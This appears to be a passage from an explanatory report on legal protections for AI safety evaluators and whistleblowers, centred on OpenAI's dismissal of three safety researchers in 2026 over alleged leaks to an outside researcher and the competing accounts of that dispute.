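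SB 53's whistleblower protections probably would not cover external testers, because those protections apply to a developer's employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A METR researcher who works in Anthropic's offices is still METR's employee. The EU's broader whistleblower rules protect self-employed contractors and people who work for a company's contractors, and the AI Act applies those rules to violations of the Act. The rules favour reports through official channels and protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

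Outside evaluators are harder to protect than employees. A court can reinstate a dismissed employee or award back pay, but it has no similar remedy for an evaluator that a developer stops inviting. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed organisations from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. This protection would help an honest assessor who missed something, but it would not stop a developer from suing over a breach of confidentiality.

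### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Employees who talk to evaluators take a different risk, that of being fired. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, and early reports said they had allegedly shared it with an outside safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* noted that those reports identified neither the information nor the organisation.

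*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, gives more detail. After a news story about the design of OpenAI's model Astra, the company investigated the three because it suspected them of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside researcher. Balesni said investigators named this person as Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. Greenblatt denied being the source of any confidential information in the story.

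OpenAI defended the dismissals by saying that the three had broken clear policies. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

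All three denied sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it did not object to the access itself.

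According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The timing makes this suspicion understandable, since they had been arguing for more outside scrutiny and against model designs that are harder to monitor. But the timing does not show that they followed confidentiality rules. OpenAI may also be unable to describe the leaked information without disclosing it again. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that the company did not say whether it had told the three about the further breach it alleged. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the messages and the company's findings.

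Even if Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53 might not have protected his conversations with METR. The law protects employees who report certain dangers or violations to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. That list does not include outside evaluators, even those the developer has invited in. Lawmakers could add evaluators whom a developer has formally engaged, at least for information within the scope of their work.

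Until then, employees depend on the developer's own rules. Korbak wants companies to state clearly how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic's list of what its staff may not share with METR is fairly clear. Before their first interview, the three specialists could ask the developer to give every interviewee a similar written list of the topics and messaging systems it permits. If a dispute arose later, both sides could compare what an employee had said with what the developer had allowed.
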